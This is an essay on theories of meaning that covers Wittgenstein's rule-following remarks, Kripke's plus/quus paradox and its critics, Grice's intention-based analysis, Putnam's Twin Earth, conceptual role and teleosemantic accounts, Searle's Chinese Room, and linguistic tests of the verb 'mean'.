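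Wittgenstein tests the idea that reading is deriving the sounds from the letters by a rule. To make the deriving visible, he imagines a pupil who copies out a text using a table of printed letters and their handwritten forms. If the pupil always writes b for A and c for B, he is still going by the table, though in an odd way. If he writes n for the first A, o for the next and p for the one after that, he may still be going by the table, but Wittgenstein can find no dividing line between this procedure and a random one. He compares looking for the essence of deriving to stripping an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke, and concludes that "reading", too, covers a family of cases.

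He also imagines people, or other creatures, trained as reading machines. Early on, a pupil makes a sound that happens to be right for the word in front of him. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. Later the pupil gets one word after another right, and the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he read, unless we define this, for example as the first word in the first run of fifty that he gets right. We could say that a machine such as a pianola began to read when someone connected certain parts by wires, but the change in the pupil when he began to read was a change in his behaviour.

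One might object that we know too little about the brain, and that with better knowledge we could see when the reading connection formed. Wittgenstein asks the objector what he actually knows about this, and suspects that he finds the picture convincing before he has any evidence. This was a fair question in the 1940s. If neuroscientists found such a connection, they could say exactly when someone read their first word, but Wittgenstein would presumably say they were defining reading by that connection, as one might define angina by a bacillus.

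In sections 359 and 360, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He also asks whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. When an imagined speaker objects that a machine surely can't think, Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. According to him, people say that something thinks only if it is a human being or "what is like one".

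Here Wittgenstein is describing when people apply the word, not denying that machines could ever think. He adds that people also apply it to dolls, and no doubt to spirits. He doesn't say how like a human being a thing must be, or in what respects. When he imagines a chair talking to itself, he says we want to know how the chair is supposed to resemble a person, and whether, for instance, its head is at the top of the back. Elsewhere he says that he is not of the *opinion* that his friend has a soul. He doesn't treat his friend's thinking as a hypothesis about what goes on inside the man. This seems true of how people treat their friends, but it gives little guidance about things that resemble human beings in some ways and differ greatly in others.

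### Experiencing the meaning of a word

The remark about the friend comes from what earlier editions of *Philosophical Investigations* called Part II. The fourth edition (2009) renames it *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment* and warns readers that it is work in progress, mostly from 1948 and 1949. In it, Wittgenstein returns to the experiences he had refused to identify with meaning.

A person can say "March" as an order, then as the name of the month, and feel a difference. If he repeats a word ten times, it may turn into a mere sound. But these experiences seem to matter little to communication. A court may need to know how a man meant the word "bank", and it can infer this from facts about his intentions, but it won't care how he experienced the word. Two people may agree to use "tower" as a code for the bank. When one says "Now go to the tower", the other goes to the bank, even if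 "tower" still feels strange to him in this use.

Wittgenstein asks what someone would lack if he never experienced the meaning of a word. He compares this person to someone with "aspect-blindness", who can find both a black cross and a white cross in a figure but never sees the figure change from one to the other. In other manuscripts of the period, he calls the person who lacks the experience of meaning "meaning-blind". Such a person could explain both senses of "bank" and tell a court which one he had meant. Wittgenstein also considers a man who says that "if" and "but" feel the same to him, and holds that we would think he understood the words if he used them as we do.

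The defect would be more like lacking an ear for music. A meaning-blind person would see no familiar faces in words and feel no attachment to them. But this loss may be more closely tied to use than the court case suggests. Wittgenstein says that our feelings about words show in how we choose them. Someone who never felt that a word was slightly wrong would probably write poetry badly, though he could still buy bread and sign a lease.

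Such experiences may also be among the exceptions to section 43. A person who says "March" aloud, with the meaning of an order, isn't ordering anyone to do anything, so "meaning" here doesn't refer to what he is doing with the word. Wittgenstein thinks we borrow the expression from ordinary talk about meaning. He compares this with his own inclination to say that Wednesday is fat and Tuesday lean. He could explain "fat" only in the usual way, not by pointing to Wednesday, and only someone who knows the word's usual meaning could feel the inclination.

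### 68 + 57

In section 185, Wittgenstein returns to the pupil who has learnt to write out the numbers. The teacher has taught him to obey orders such as "+2" and has tested him up to 1000. When told to continue beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. The teacher insists that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But the teacher need not have thought of that step when he gave the order, and he can't have thought of every such step, because there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein allows that the teacher would have said "1002" if anyone had asked, and likens this to saying "If he had fallen into the water, I should have jumped in after him."

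A fuller statement of the rule won't help, because the pupil could misunderstand that too, just as someone could misread each new arrow in the *Blue Book*. Section 201 begins with the resulting paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because every course of action can be interpreted as following the rule.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke built an argument on this paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the book the most widely discussed commentary on the subject. Kripke was careful about how much of the argument he attributed to Wittgenstein, describing it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

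Kripke supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, so a reader who has added larger numbers can choose a larger example.) He works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that he is misusing the sign "+", because what he used to mean by it was not *plus* but *quus*. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines quus like this:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

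Every sum that Kripke has done fits quus as well as plus. If he used to mean quus, he must answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57 to keep using "+" as he did before. Nobody disputes that 68 plus 57 is 125. As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the sceptic asks what makes Kripke so sure that he used to mean plus. The sceptic even allows him a complete and accurate record of everything he has done and everything that has passed through his mind. Nothing in that record seems to settle what he meant, so the difficulty isn't that he may have forgotten. Arithmetic is the clearest case, but the question applies to other words too. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* asks what makes "table" a word for tables, and one can ask the same question about a neural network.

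Kripke can't reply that he once told himself to answer 125, because he had never considered this sum. He gave himself only a finite number of examples, and they all fit both functions. He might say that he learnt a procedure for adding, in which he put two heaps of marbles together and counted the result. But perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it normally unless it combines two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

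He might instead say that meaning plus is an experience with a special quality he can recognise. Kripke answers that if he had a peculiar headache whenever he thought of "+", the headache wouldn't show him that he should say 125. Plus is also a simpler function than quus, and scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses, but simplicity helps only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, which the sceptic doubts.

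### The reply from dispositions

Kripke gives most space to a reply that appeals to the sums he would have done, not just the ones he did. If someone had asked him for 68 + 57 last year, he would have said 125. So perhaps meaning plus by "+" is being disposed to answer any question "x + y = ?" with the sum. A person who meant quus would have a different disposition, even if they never had occasion to show it.

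Kripke objects that a speaker's dispositions, like his past sums, are finite. Some numbers are so long that the speaker would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give their sum. A defender of the dispositional account can appeal to what the speaker would answer if he had a longer life and a larger brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what the speaker would say if someone stuffed his skull with extra brain matter, and that he might go mad. If we stipulate that he could still carry out his intentions concerning "+", we assume that he has an intention to add. This objection isn't decisive, since physicists can say how an ideal gas would behave without knowing what would happen if someone tried to make one. But the defender still has to say which idealisation is the right one.

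Mistakes are harder to deal with. Some people regularly forget to carry, and for 68 + 57 they are disposed to say 115. We want to say that they mean plus and get the answer wrong, but on the simple dispositional account they mean some other function and get it right. Counting only the answers they would stick to after correction doesn't solve the problem, because some people resist correction and others would accept a wrong one. If we count only the answers they give when they are working properly, we need to say what working properly is without mentioning addition. The same problem arose for the holes in the paper roll of Raleigh's pianola, and it would arise again for a brain state that produced the answers.

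Kripke's third objection is that a disposition is the wrong sort of thing to constitute meaning. It determines what a speaker *will* or would say, while what he meant by "+" determines what he *should* say. This is probably the most influential of the objections, though it isn't clear how much "should" it requires. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill wrongly to cheat a customer still means plus by "+", and he breaks no separate obligation to use the sign correctly. His answer is false, and he ought not to cheat. Perhaps that is all the "should" there is, in which case a theory of meaning needs to explain how an answer can be incorrect, but not the duty to answer correctly, which comes from honesty.

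Kripke also considers the view that meaning plus is a state of its own kind, unlike a disposition or an experience. He calls this view desperate because it leaves the state mysterious and because he can't see how any state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many addition problems. He concludes on the sceptic's behalf that no fact about a person, whether conscious or hidden in the brain, makes it true that the person meant plus.

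### What a community can add

Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution", which accepts that there are no facts about what a person means by a word, but doesn't conclude that nobody means anything. It tries to explain talk about meaning without such facts. Kripke asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by '+'" and how saying it is useful to them, rather than what would make it true.

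If we consider Jones on his own, we can say only that he answers as he feels inclined to. We can't distinguish an answer that is right from one that merely seems right to him. Other people, however, can compare his answers with theirs. A teacher says that a child has mastered addition once the child gives the teacher's own answers in enough simple cases and makes no bizarre mistakes in the rest. This judgement matters in practice, because a customer can expect to agree about the bill with a grocer who means addition by "+". If the grocer began to answer 5, the customer would stop saying that he meant addition. On this view, an inner state can't fix what a person means, because the judgement that he means addition doesn't describe a state of him.

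One objection is that the community's record is as finite as Jones's. It too has never added some pairs of numbers, and all its members might make the same mistake. The British philosopher Crispin Wright (1984) holds that a community can no more supply an objective meaning that settles the right answer in advance than a solitary speaker can, though a weaker notion of correctness may survive. Kripke could partly agree. He warns that he isn't defining the right answer as the one most people would give, since that would only be a dispositional account applied to a crowd. But then 125 is correct because 68 plus 57 is 125, and the community's agreement explains only why people can usefully call one another's answers correct.

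Some of Wittgenstein's remarks favour a role for other people. He says that to obey a rule is a custom, and that people who use a language agree "in form of life". He also thinks it important that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. But he asks whether only one man could obey a rule *and* do so only once in his life, which leaves it unclear whether he thinks other people or other occasions are necessary. In section 243 he imagines human beings who speak only in monologue, whose language an explorer might learn to translate.

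### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

In the second paragraph of section 201, which Kripke largely passes over, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation" and which shows in what we call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases. He proposes to keep the word "interpretation" for substituting one expression of a rule for another. If Wittgenstein is right, Kripke has treated the paradox as a conclusion when it was meant as a reason to reject the assumption that grasping a rule is always an interpretation.

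John McDowell made this charge in "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984). He thinks the sceptic's argument depends on assuming that whatever comes before a person's mind is like a sign that needs interpreting before anything can accord with it. A walker brought up with signposts sees which way the sign points, without first seeing a board and then deciding that the pointed end shows the way. His training makes this possible, and so does the custom of using signposts, without which the sign wouldn't point anywhere.

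McDowell's later work applies the thought to intentions. If Kripke intended to add, his intention already settles that answering 125 carries it out, and nothing further has to connect the two. McDowell can therefore say that a state of mind fixes what a person means, provided that we describe it as the intention to add. He denies that we can build the intention out of an image, a feeling or a pattern in the brain, described without mentioning what it is about. A sceptic will complain that this is the mysterious state that Kripke called desperate. McDowell answers that it looks mysterious only to someone who already accepts the assumption about signs. He may be right, but this explains very little about how a child who lacks such intentions comes to have them, beyond the fact that adults train him.

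Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), also accuse Kripke of misreading section 201, but they draw a different lesson from it. They hold that a rule and the acts that accord with it are not two separate things, so neither an inner mechanism nor a community's verdict is needed to connect them. Knowing what the order "+2" requires includes knowing that 1002 comes after 1000, and someone who doubts this doesn't understand the order. They see no reason in principle why a person living alone couldn't follow a rule, as long as he has a regular practice that includes noticing and correcting his mistakes.

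The sceptic can grant that 125 accords with the rule for plus and 5 with the rule for quus, and still ask which rule Kripke was following. Baker and Hacker would answer with the ordinary criteria. Wittgenstein says that the criterion for how someone means a formula is, for example, the way we always use it and are taught to use it. If a person learnt addition at school, explains it in the usual way and corrects a child who answers 5, that person meant plus. The sceptic is right that this evidence doesn't logically exclude quus, but B's right to say "Now I can go on" didn't depend on excluding every alternative either. On their view, no inner state fixes meaning. Brain processes may explain why a person can add, but understanding is the ability, and its criteria are what the person does and says.

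Paul Horwich accepts more of what Kripke attacks. In *Meaning* (1998), he takes "meaning is use" as the start of a theory and defends a version of the dispositional reply. He thinks each word has a basic regularity of use that, together with other factors, explains everything else people do with it. For "and", it is roughly the tendency to accept "p and q" when, and only when, one accepts both p and q. For "+", one might suggest a tendency to accept a few general principles, such as $x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1$. That tendency is finite, and people who have it can still forget to carry, because tiredness and haste also affect what they say. Someone who meant quus would have a different basic tendency, with an exception for large numbers.

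Horwich denies that we must be able to read the infinitely many correct answers off such a regularity. Kripke assumes that a fact which constitutes meaning plus must by itself single out the function plus, and Horwich thinks this asks too much. Once we know that a word with a certain basic use means plus, we can add the trivial point that a word which means plus stands for plus, and then work out the answers by arithmetic. He also thinks the "should" need not be part of what meaning plus consists in, because people want to believe what is true, and this is enough to explain why someone who means plus should say 125.

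The weak point is the step that pairs the basic use with plus, since this is what the sceptic asked about. Horwich can say that the pairing is justified because it best explains how people use the word, as with other discoveries about what something consists in. If that is acceptable, an inner state may help fix meaning, because the basic regularity presumably has a cause in the brain, but the state would matter only because it produces that regularity. Two people whose brains produced it in different ways would still mean the same by "+". Someone who had the headache Kripke describes but added differently would mean something else.

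## Attempts at a single account of meaning, 1957 to 1990

From the late 1950s, several philosophers tried to give the general account of meaning that Wittgenstein had avoided. They looked to speakers' intentions, speakers' surroundings, the roles of symbols in thinking, and biological history. None of them went back to mental images or to a silent act that accompanies the words.

### Grice's three intentions

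Grice first rejects a simpler theory, on which a sign means something because it tends to cause certain beliefs in hearers and to be caused by such beliefs in speakers. People who see a man putting on a tail coat may conclude he is going to a dance, but the coat doesn't mean this in the way a sentence would. Telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make him think Jones is tall, but being tall isn't part of what "athlete" means. The theory also leaves out what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion, which Grice suspects is the more basic notion.

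Grice reaches his own analysis through counterexamples. The first shows that meaning something takes more than intending to produce a belief. A man who drops someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that its owner did it, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because he hopes nobody will notice what he is up to. The second shows that also intending the audience to recognise the intention isn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But he is showing her that John is dead rather than telling her, since the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

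Grice brings out what is missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife behaving too familiarly with another man, it will make him suspicious even if he thinks I left it out by accident. If I draw the same scene, the drawing will persuade him only if he realises that I am trying to tell him something and not just doodling. A speaker therefore means something by an utterance if he produces it with three intentions:

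1. that it should have a certain effect on an audience, such as a belief;
2. that the audience should recognise the first intention;
3. that this recognition should help to bring about the effect.

Grice adds that recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a *reason* to respond as intended. If someone always blushed when he recognised that a special grunt was supposed to make him blush, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything.

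Grice hopes to explain word meaning as, roughly, what people in general intend to bring about by using a word. He calls this a first shot and sees that it may not always work. For example, a red traffic light means that traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody in the city government meant this each time the light changed.

Grice denies that explaining meaning by intentions amounts to "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences", such as the inner act that the *Blue Book* failed to find. Speakers seldom formulate a plan, he says, and even a plan doesn't settle what they intend. A man might plan to throw a letter in the dustbin and find himself taking it to the post. We usually judge what a speaker intended by what people normally convey with those words, or by what would suit the speaker's obvious purpose. Grice is close to Wittgenstein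 here, but they differ over whether one kind of meaning can explain the others.

The American philosopher John Searle gave a well-known counterexample. Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War, and he wants them to think he is German. The only German he knows is a line from a Goethe poem that means "Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He recites it, hoping they will recognise that he wants them to believe he is a German soldier, and will believe it for that reason. He seems to have all three intentions, but it is hard to accept that he meant "I am a German soldier" by these words. Perhaps what someone can mean by a sentence depends partly on what the sentence already means. If so, speaker's meaning can't be the whole foundation of word meaning.

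### Senses and speech acts

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, Grice warned that "senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity," a principle he called Modified Occam's Razor, which bears directly on the odd-job claim. If people regularly use a word in two ways, we should, other things being equal, give it one sense and explain the second use by what speakers can expect their hearers to work out. For example, someone who says that a thing looks red to him often suggests some doubt about its colour. But he can add that he doesn't mean to imply any doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what he means can then be true even though no doubt exists. The suggestion of doubt often accompanies the sentence but isn't part of its meaning.

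Simplicity alone is a weak reason to posit fewer senses of a word, since a language may have more senses than it needs. Bontly, in *Modified Occam's Razor* (2005), argues that the principle is more plausible given certain assumptions about how people acquire language. A child who can work out a new use of a word from an old one has one fewer sense to learn.

Grice eventually applied the same economy to "mean" itself. In 1957 he had written of natural and nonnatural "senses". In "Meaning Revisited" (1982), he suggested that they share a root idea, that if *x* means *y*, then *y* is in some way a consequence of *x*. He also told a story in which a creature's groan is at first a natural sign of pain. The creature then learns to groan on purpose, others notice that it is doing so, and in the end the groan alone can give them reason to believe it is in pain. The story makes it plausible that nonnatural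 meaning could grow out of natural meaning. However, "consequence" covers two different relations here, because rain follows from clouds by physics, while a full bus follows from three rings only if the conductor is reliable.

Searle attacked use theories on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts*, the ordinary language movement in mid-century philosophy broadly equated an expression's meaning with its use. In *Three Fallacies in Contemporary Philosophy*, a chapter of his book *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle objects that this encouraged philosophers to confuse what a word means with the act people perform by uttering it. Calling something good is usually commending it, so some philosophers explained the meaning of "good" by saying that people use it to commend. But saying "If this is good, we should buy two" or asking "Is it good?" doesn't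 commend anything. The word seems to mean the same in these sentences as in "This is good", so its meaning can't be the act of commending.

The objection also applies to the argument that "meaning" is an odd-job word. People may say "She meant it" as a warning, but "If she meant it, we need a new treasurer" doesn't give that warning, and "meant" has the same meaning in both. So the fact that people do different things with whole sentences is poor evidence that a word in them has different meanings. Wittgenstein can reply that asking and supposing are also uses, and that he never took a word's use to be a single act. He would then need to explain which differences in use matter, which he doesn't do in comparing the word to an odd-job man.

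### Twin Earth

Grice and Searle both explained meaning largely through what speakers do and intend. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that no description of an individual speaker could be enough to explain meaning. He argued against holding two assumptions together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever the rest of the world was like. The second is that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things it is true of. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

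Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" from a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, XYZ for short. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart, Oscar on Earth has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, but his counterpart is talking about XYZ.

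He argues that the words already differed in meaning in 1750 because people explain "water" by pointing to samples. Something counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of the stuff they have called by that name, and chemists may take a long time to find out what makes it the same. Someone could object that in 1750 the word covered both liquids, as "jade" covers two different minerals. The comparison shows that a community can use one word for two substances or restrict it to one, and perhaps that nothing in 1750 settled which it would do with "water".

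Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, because other people can tell the difference and he uses the word as they do. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. Similarly, people who buy wedding rings can talk about gold and leave the testing to jewellers. He says that philosophers have thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use, but that some are more like steamships, which need a crew.

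Putnam's assumption about psychological states covers memories and dispositions as well as conscious episodes. His argument therefore reaches further than the *Blue Book*'s search for an act of meaning, which an unconscious process might have escaped. But he didn't conclude that meaning is a loose collection of uses. He proposed a standard form for describing the meaning of any word, with at least four components. For "water" they would be:

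- its grammatical category, a mass noun;
- its general category, a liquid and a natural kind;
- the *stereotype*, what speakers are expected to associate with it, such as being colourless, transparent and thirst-quenching;
- the extension, which is H₂O, give or take impurities.

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) gives a single account of word meaning with four components: syntactic markers, semantic markers, a stereotype and an extension. The first three describe what a speaker knows. The extension depends on the world and on other speakers, and no speaker needs to know that water is H2O for "water" to refer to it. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" has a different chemical makeup, therefore share the first three components and differ in the fourth. The account does not cover other uses of "meant", such as "I meant him" and "She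 meant it".

Putnam observes that a visitor to Twin Earth might report that "water" there means XYZ, but wouldn't say that *the meaning* of "water" there is XYZ, unless perhaps every adult speaker knew the formula. He concludes that the verb "means" can mean "has as its extension", but the noun "meaning" never means "extension". This supports the many-uses view more than he seems to have intended.

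### Roles and functions

Ned Block, another American philosopher, thought the part of meaning that the two Oscars share was useful for psychology. Both reach for a glass when thirsty and put out a fire with what comes from the tap, and a psychologist would explain their behaviour in the same way. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) recommends explaining this shared part by the role a symbol plays in a person's thinking. The theory, *conceptual role semantics*, applies to words and to whatever symbols a brain or a computer works with. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) presents it as an extension of the use theory that adds a symbol's role in perception, thought and decision to a word's role among people. The role includes how the symbol would function in circumstances that never arise.

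Block's central example is a beginner in physics, who meets "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together. Nobody can define them all for him in words he already knows. He learns to use them with one another to solve problems and interpret experiments, and once he can do this he seems to have nothing more to learn about their meaning. The theory also explains why "I am about to be run over" and "He is about to be run over" lead to different behaviour even when both are about the same man. Block combined a word's role with a second factor, its relation to things in the world, to account for words such as "elm" and "water".

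It is hard to decide how much of a word's role belongs to its meaning. Someone who thinks that whales are fish draws different conclusions from "whale" than a zoologist does. If every difference counts, hardly any two people mean the same thing by any word. If only some count, the theory needs a way of choosing them. It also has Kripke's problem, since a person who regularly forgets to carry has a mistaken role for "+".

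Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) offers an answer to the question about mistakes. On her account, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they survived and were copied. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing an egg, though most never do. Words and sentence forms have a similar history. People keep saying "It's raining", and others keep listening, because the sentence has produced true beliefs often enough to benefit both. Producing true beliefs remains its function even when someone uses it to lie.

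This offers a definition of "good condition" for Raleigh's pianola that doesn't take the meaning of the holes for granted. Millikan applied the idea directly to Kripke's sceptic in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Past hoverflies made only finitely many turns, so those turns also fit a bent rule with an exception for some speed that has never come up. Millikan answers that only the straight rule explains why the males caught females and had offspring, because the exception contributed nothing. Addition is harder to explain this way because our ancestors didn't survive by adding large numbers. Its rule has to come from a more general capacity to learn, and it isn't obvious that evolution favoured exactly the capacity that leads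 people to plus rather than a bent rule.

On her account, if molecules happened to come together into an exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have no history. Many people find this incredible. Block's role theory would immediately give the duplicate at least the thinking side of meaning. Whether function can provide a standard of correctness for states inside a language model is a later question.

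### The Chinese Room

If meaning is a role in a system of symbols, a computer could apparently have it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer no, although the story doesn't mention this, and Schank's program could do the same. Searle objects to the view that such a program literally understands the story, which he calls *strong AI*, but not to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

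Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in reply. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules a program, though he doesn't know this. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

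Searle's answers in Chinese look as good from outside as his answers in English, yet he understands only the English. He has everything that running the program would give a computer, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. In his terms, symbols handled only by shape have syntax but no semantics. He says that a machine could obviously think, because we are such machines. He thinks that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that something else could do so only if it had equivalent powers.

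The *systems reply* is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the charge that the example directs us to the wrong agent. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that a subsystem in him understands it, Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if turning inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, we might have to say that stomachs understand.

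Searle's reply is less secure than it looks, because what is true of a whole needn't be true of everything it contains. A pregnant woman, for example, may be awake while the child inside her is asleep. But Searle is right that defenders of the systems reply need some reason to say the system understands besides its good answers, since the dispute was about whether such answers show understanding. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport tries to supply one by arguing that syntax can be enough for semantics, because an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions.

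In *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* (1989), the Hungarian philosopher J. C. Nyíri draws on Wittgenstein and on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He uses Sellars's distinction between kinds of steps in a language-game, which *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* sets out. Some steps go from one expression to another, as when a person infers "It is coloured" from "It is red". Others enter language from the world, as when someone sees a tomato and says "red", or leave it, as when someone hears "Duck!" and ducks. Nyíri claims that, on this approach, the distinction between syntactic and semantic rules loses "all its naturalness", and that Searle's argument breaks down at this point. On this view, learning to say "red" of tomatoes is learning one more use of the word, and someone who has mastered all its uses understands it.

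This undermines Searle's explanation of what the man lacks, but it hardly shows that the man understands Chinese. He has only the steps from symbols to symbols. Nyíri himself cites Daniel Dennett's term "bedridden programs" for programs that perceive and act only through language. Dennett thought such programs incapable of real understanding. Searle considered adding the other steps by putting the room inside a robot, so that some symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's legs. The man wouldn't know this, and Searle says he would understand no more than before. On Sellars's approach, though, the robot would be doing things with the symbols that the room couldn't, and the man's ignorance would matter less.

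Some of Searle's wording suggests that his argument presupposes that understanding is an inner item, which the man looks for in himself and doesn't find. He finds it "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand, and in *Scientific American* (1990) he says anyone can try the refutation for himself or herself. Near the end of the 1980 paper, he says there must be "something" about him that makes it the case that he understands English. Wittgenstein would have questioned that "must", though Searle is thinking of a biological cause, not an experience.

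By ordinary criteria the man doesn't understand Chinese, whatever he finds by introspection. He can't translate a Chinese sentence or explain a symbol to a child, and if someone shouts in Chinese that the room is on fire, he will stay where he is. But these criteria are being applied to the man, and in the systems reply the candidate for understanding is the whole system. To conclude from his case that nothing else there understands, Searle has to assume that if any understanding were present, the man would be bound to notice it or to have it himself. That assumption is close to the one Wittgenstein attacked.

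Searle also anticipates the reply that "understanding" has many kinds and degrees. He grants this but says that he needs only clear cases. He understands English well, German badly and Chinese not at all, and an adding machine understands nothing. Nyíri is less confident that the clear cases will stay clear. Wittgenstein asked his readers to look at the word "to think" as a tool, and Nyíri points out that the uses of tools can change. He expects some psychological words to change meaning if computers do things that require intelligence in people and people begin to treat computers differently. Searle could reply that this is a metaphor spreading, as when people say that a door knows when to open.

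### Testing the word "mean"

Linguists distinguish an *ambiguous* word such as "bank", which has separate senses, from a *general* one such as "aunt", which covers mothers' sisters and fathers' sisters under one sense. A *polysemous* word lies between them because it has several related senses, as "mouth" does for a face and a river. One test for different senses is to use the word once for two purposes. If the result sounds like a joke, as with "in" in "She left in a taxi and a rage", it is a *zeugma*, and the word probably has a different sense for each purpose.

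Using "mean" once to cover two cases sometimes produces a zeugma. "Those spots mean measles, and so does 'Masern'" sounds like a pun, even though *Masern* is German for measles. So does "She meant the treasurer and every word she said". But "The black clouds and the flag on the pier both mean that a storm is coming" sounds normal, although the clouds are a natural sign and the flag is a signal somebody hoisted. "The word can mean a bicycle pump, but he didn't" is only slightly strained. The verb therefore behaves like a word with one general sense in some constructions and like an ambiguous word in others.

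The test has limits. "I meant to call and you" sounds dreadful mainly because it is ungrammatical, which is not evidence about senses. Different but related senses can also pass the test. In "Lunch was delicious but lasted for hours", "lunch" stands for both food and an event. The clouds and the flag still differ by Grice's measles test, even though they can share one verb.

Other languages provide a different kind of evidence. Kripke suggested in 1977 that if a word is ambiguous, we should expect some languages to have separate and unrelated words for its senses. German has *Bank* for the institution and *Ufer* for the side of a river. Translations of the five sentences with which this discussion began use the following verbs:

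| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| "Buch" means book | *bedeuten*, *heißen* | *signifier*, *vouloir dire* |
| I meant him, not you | *meinen* | usually *parler de* (speak of) |
| She said it and meant it | *ernst meinen* (mean seriously) | *penser* (think) |
| Those clouds mean rain | *bedeuten* | *annoncer*, sometimes *signifier* |
| I meant to call | *wollen*, *vorhaben* | *vouloir*, *avoir l'intention de* |

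French often lacks the German division between what words mean and what people mean. French speakers use *vouloir dire*, literally "to want to say", to ask both what a word means and what a speaker means. The phrase links meaning to intention, somewhat as Grice did when he tried to explain word meaning through intention. *Signifier* is mostly for words, signs and events. Since the languages divide these uses differently, and French unites two that German keeps apart, "mean" looks like ordinary polysemy, one word with several related senses, and is unlikely to be an accident like "bank", whose senses are unrelated.

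The five sentences also miss some uses of "mean". Nyíri quotes a 1931 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein says that to understand the meaning of a word *heißt* to know a use. The English translation renders *heißt* as "means", used here to state what understanding amounts to. A good dictionary can distinguish this use from the one in "I meant to call" without a philosophical theory.

Much of the plurality therefore disappears in German, but some of it survives within *meinen*. *Ihn meinen* is to mean him, *Was meinst du damit?* asks what someone means by a remark, and *es ernst meinen* is to be serious. *Es gut meinen* is to mean well, and *Was meinst du?* usually asks for an opinion, which English "mean" can't do. At least two of these uses differ in more than wording, as lying shows. A liar who says that a bridge is safe intends his hearer to believe it by recognising that intention. He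 therefore satisfies all Grice's clauses and means that the bridge is safe, but he doesn't mean it.

### Rival theories or different jobs

One might reconcile these theories by treating each as an account of something different. Grice would describe what a speaker means by a remark, Putnam what a noun stands for in a community, and Block what a symbol contributes to someone's thinking. Block encourages this. He calls meaning "notoriously vague" and says that theorists have sharpened the concept for different purposes. He also complains that they seldom say which aspects they are trying to explain, which makes it hard to tell how far they disagree.

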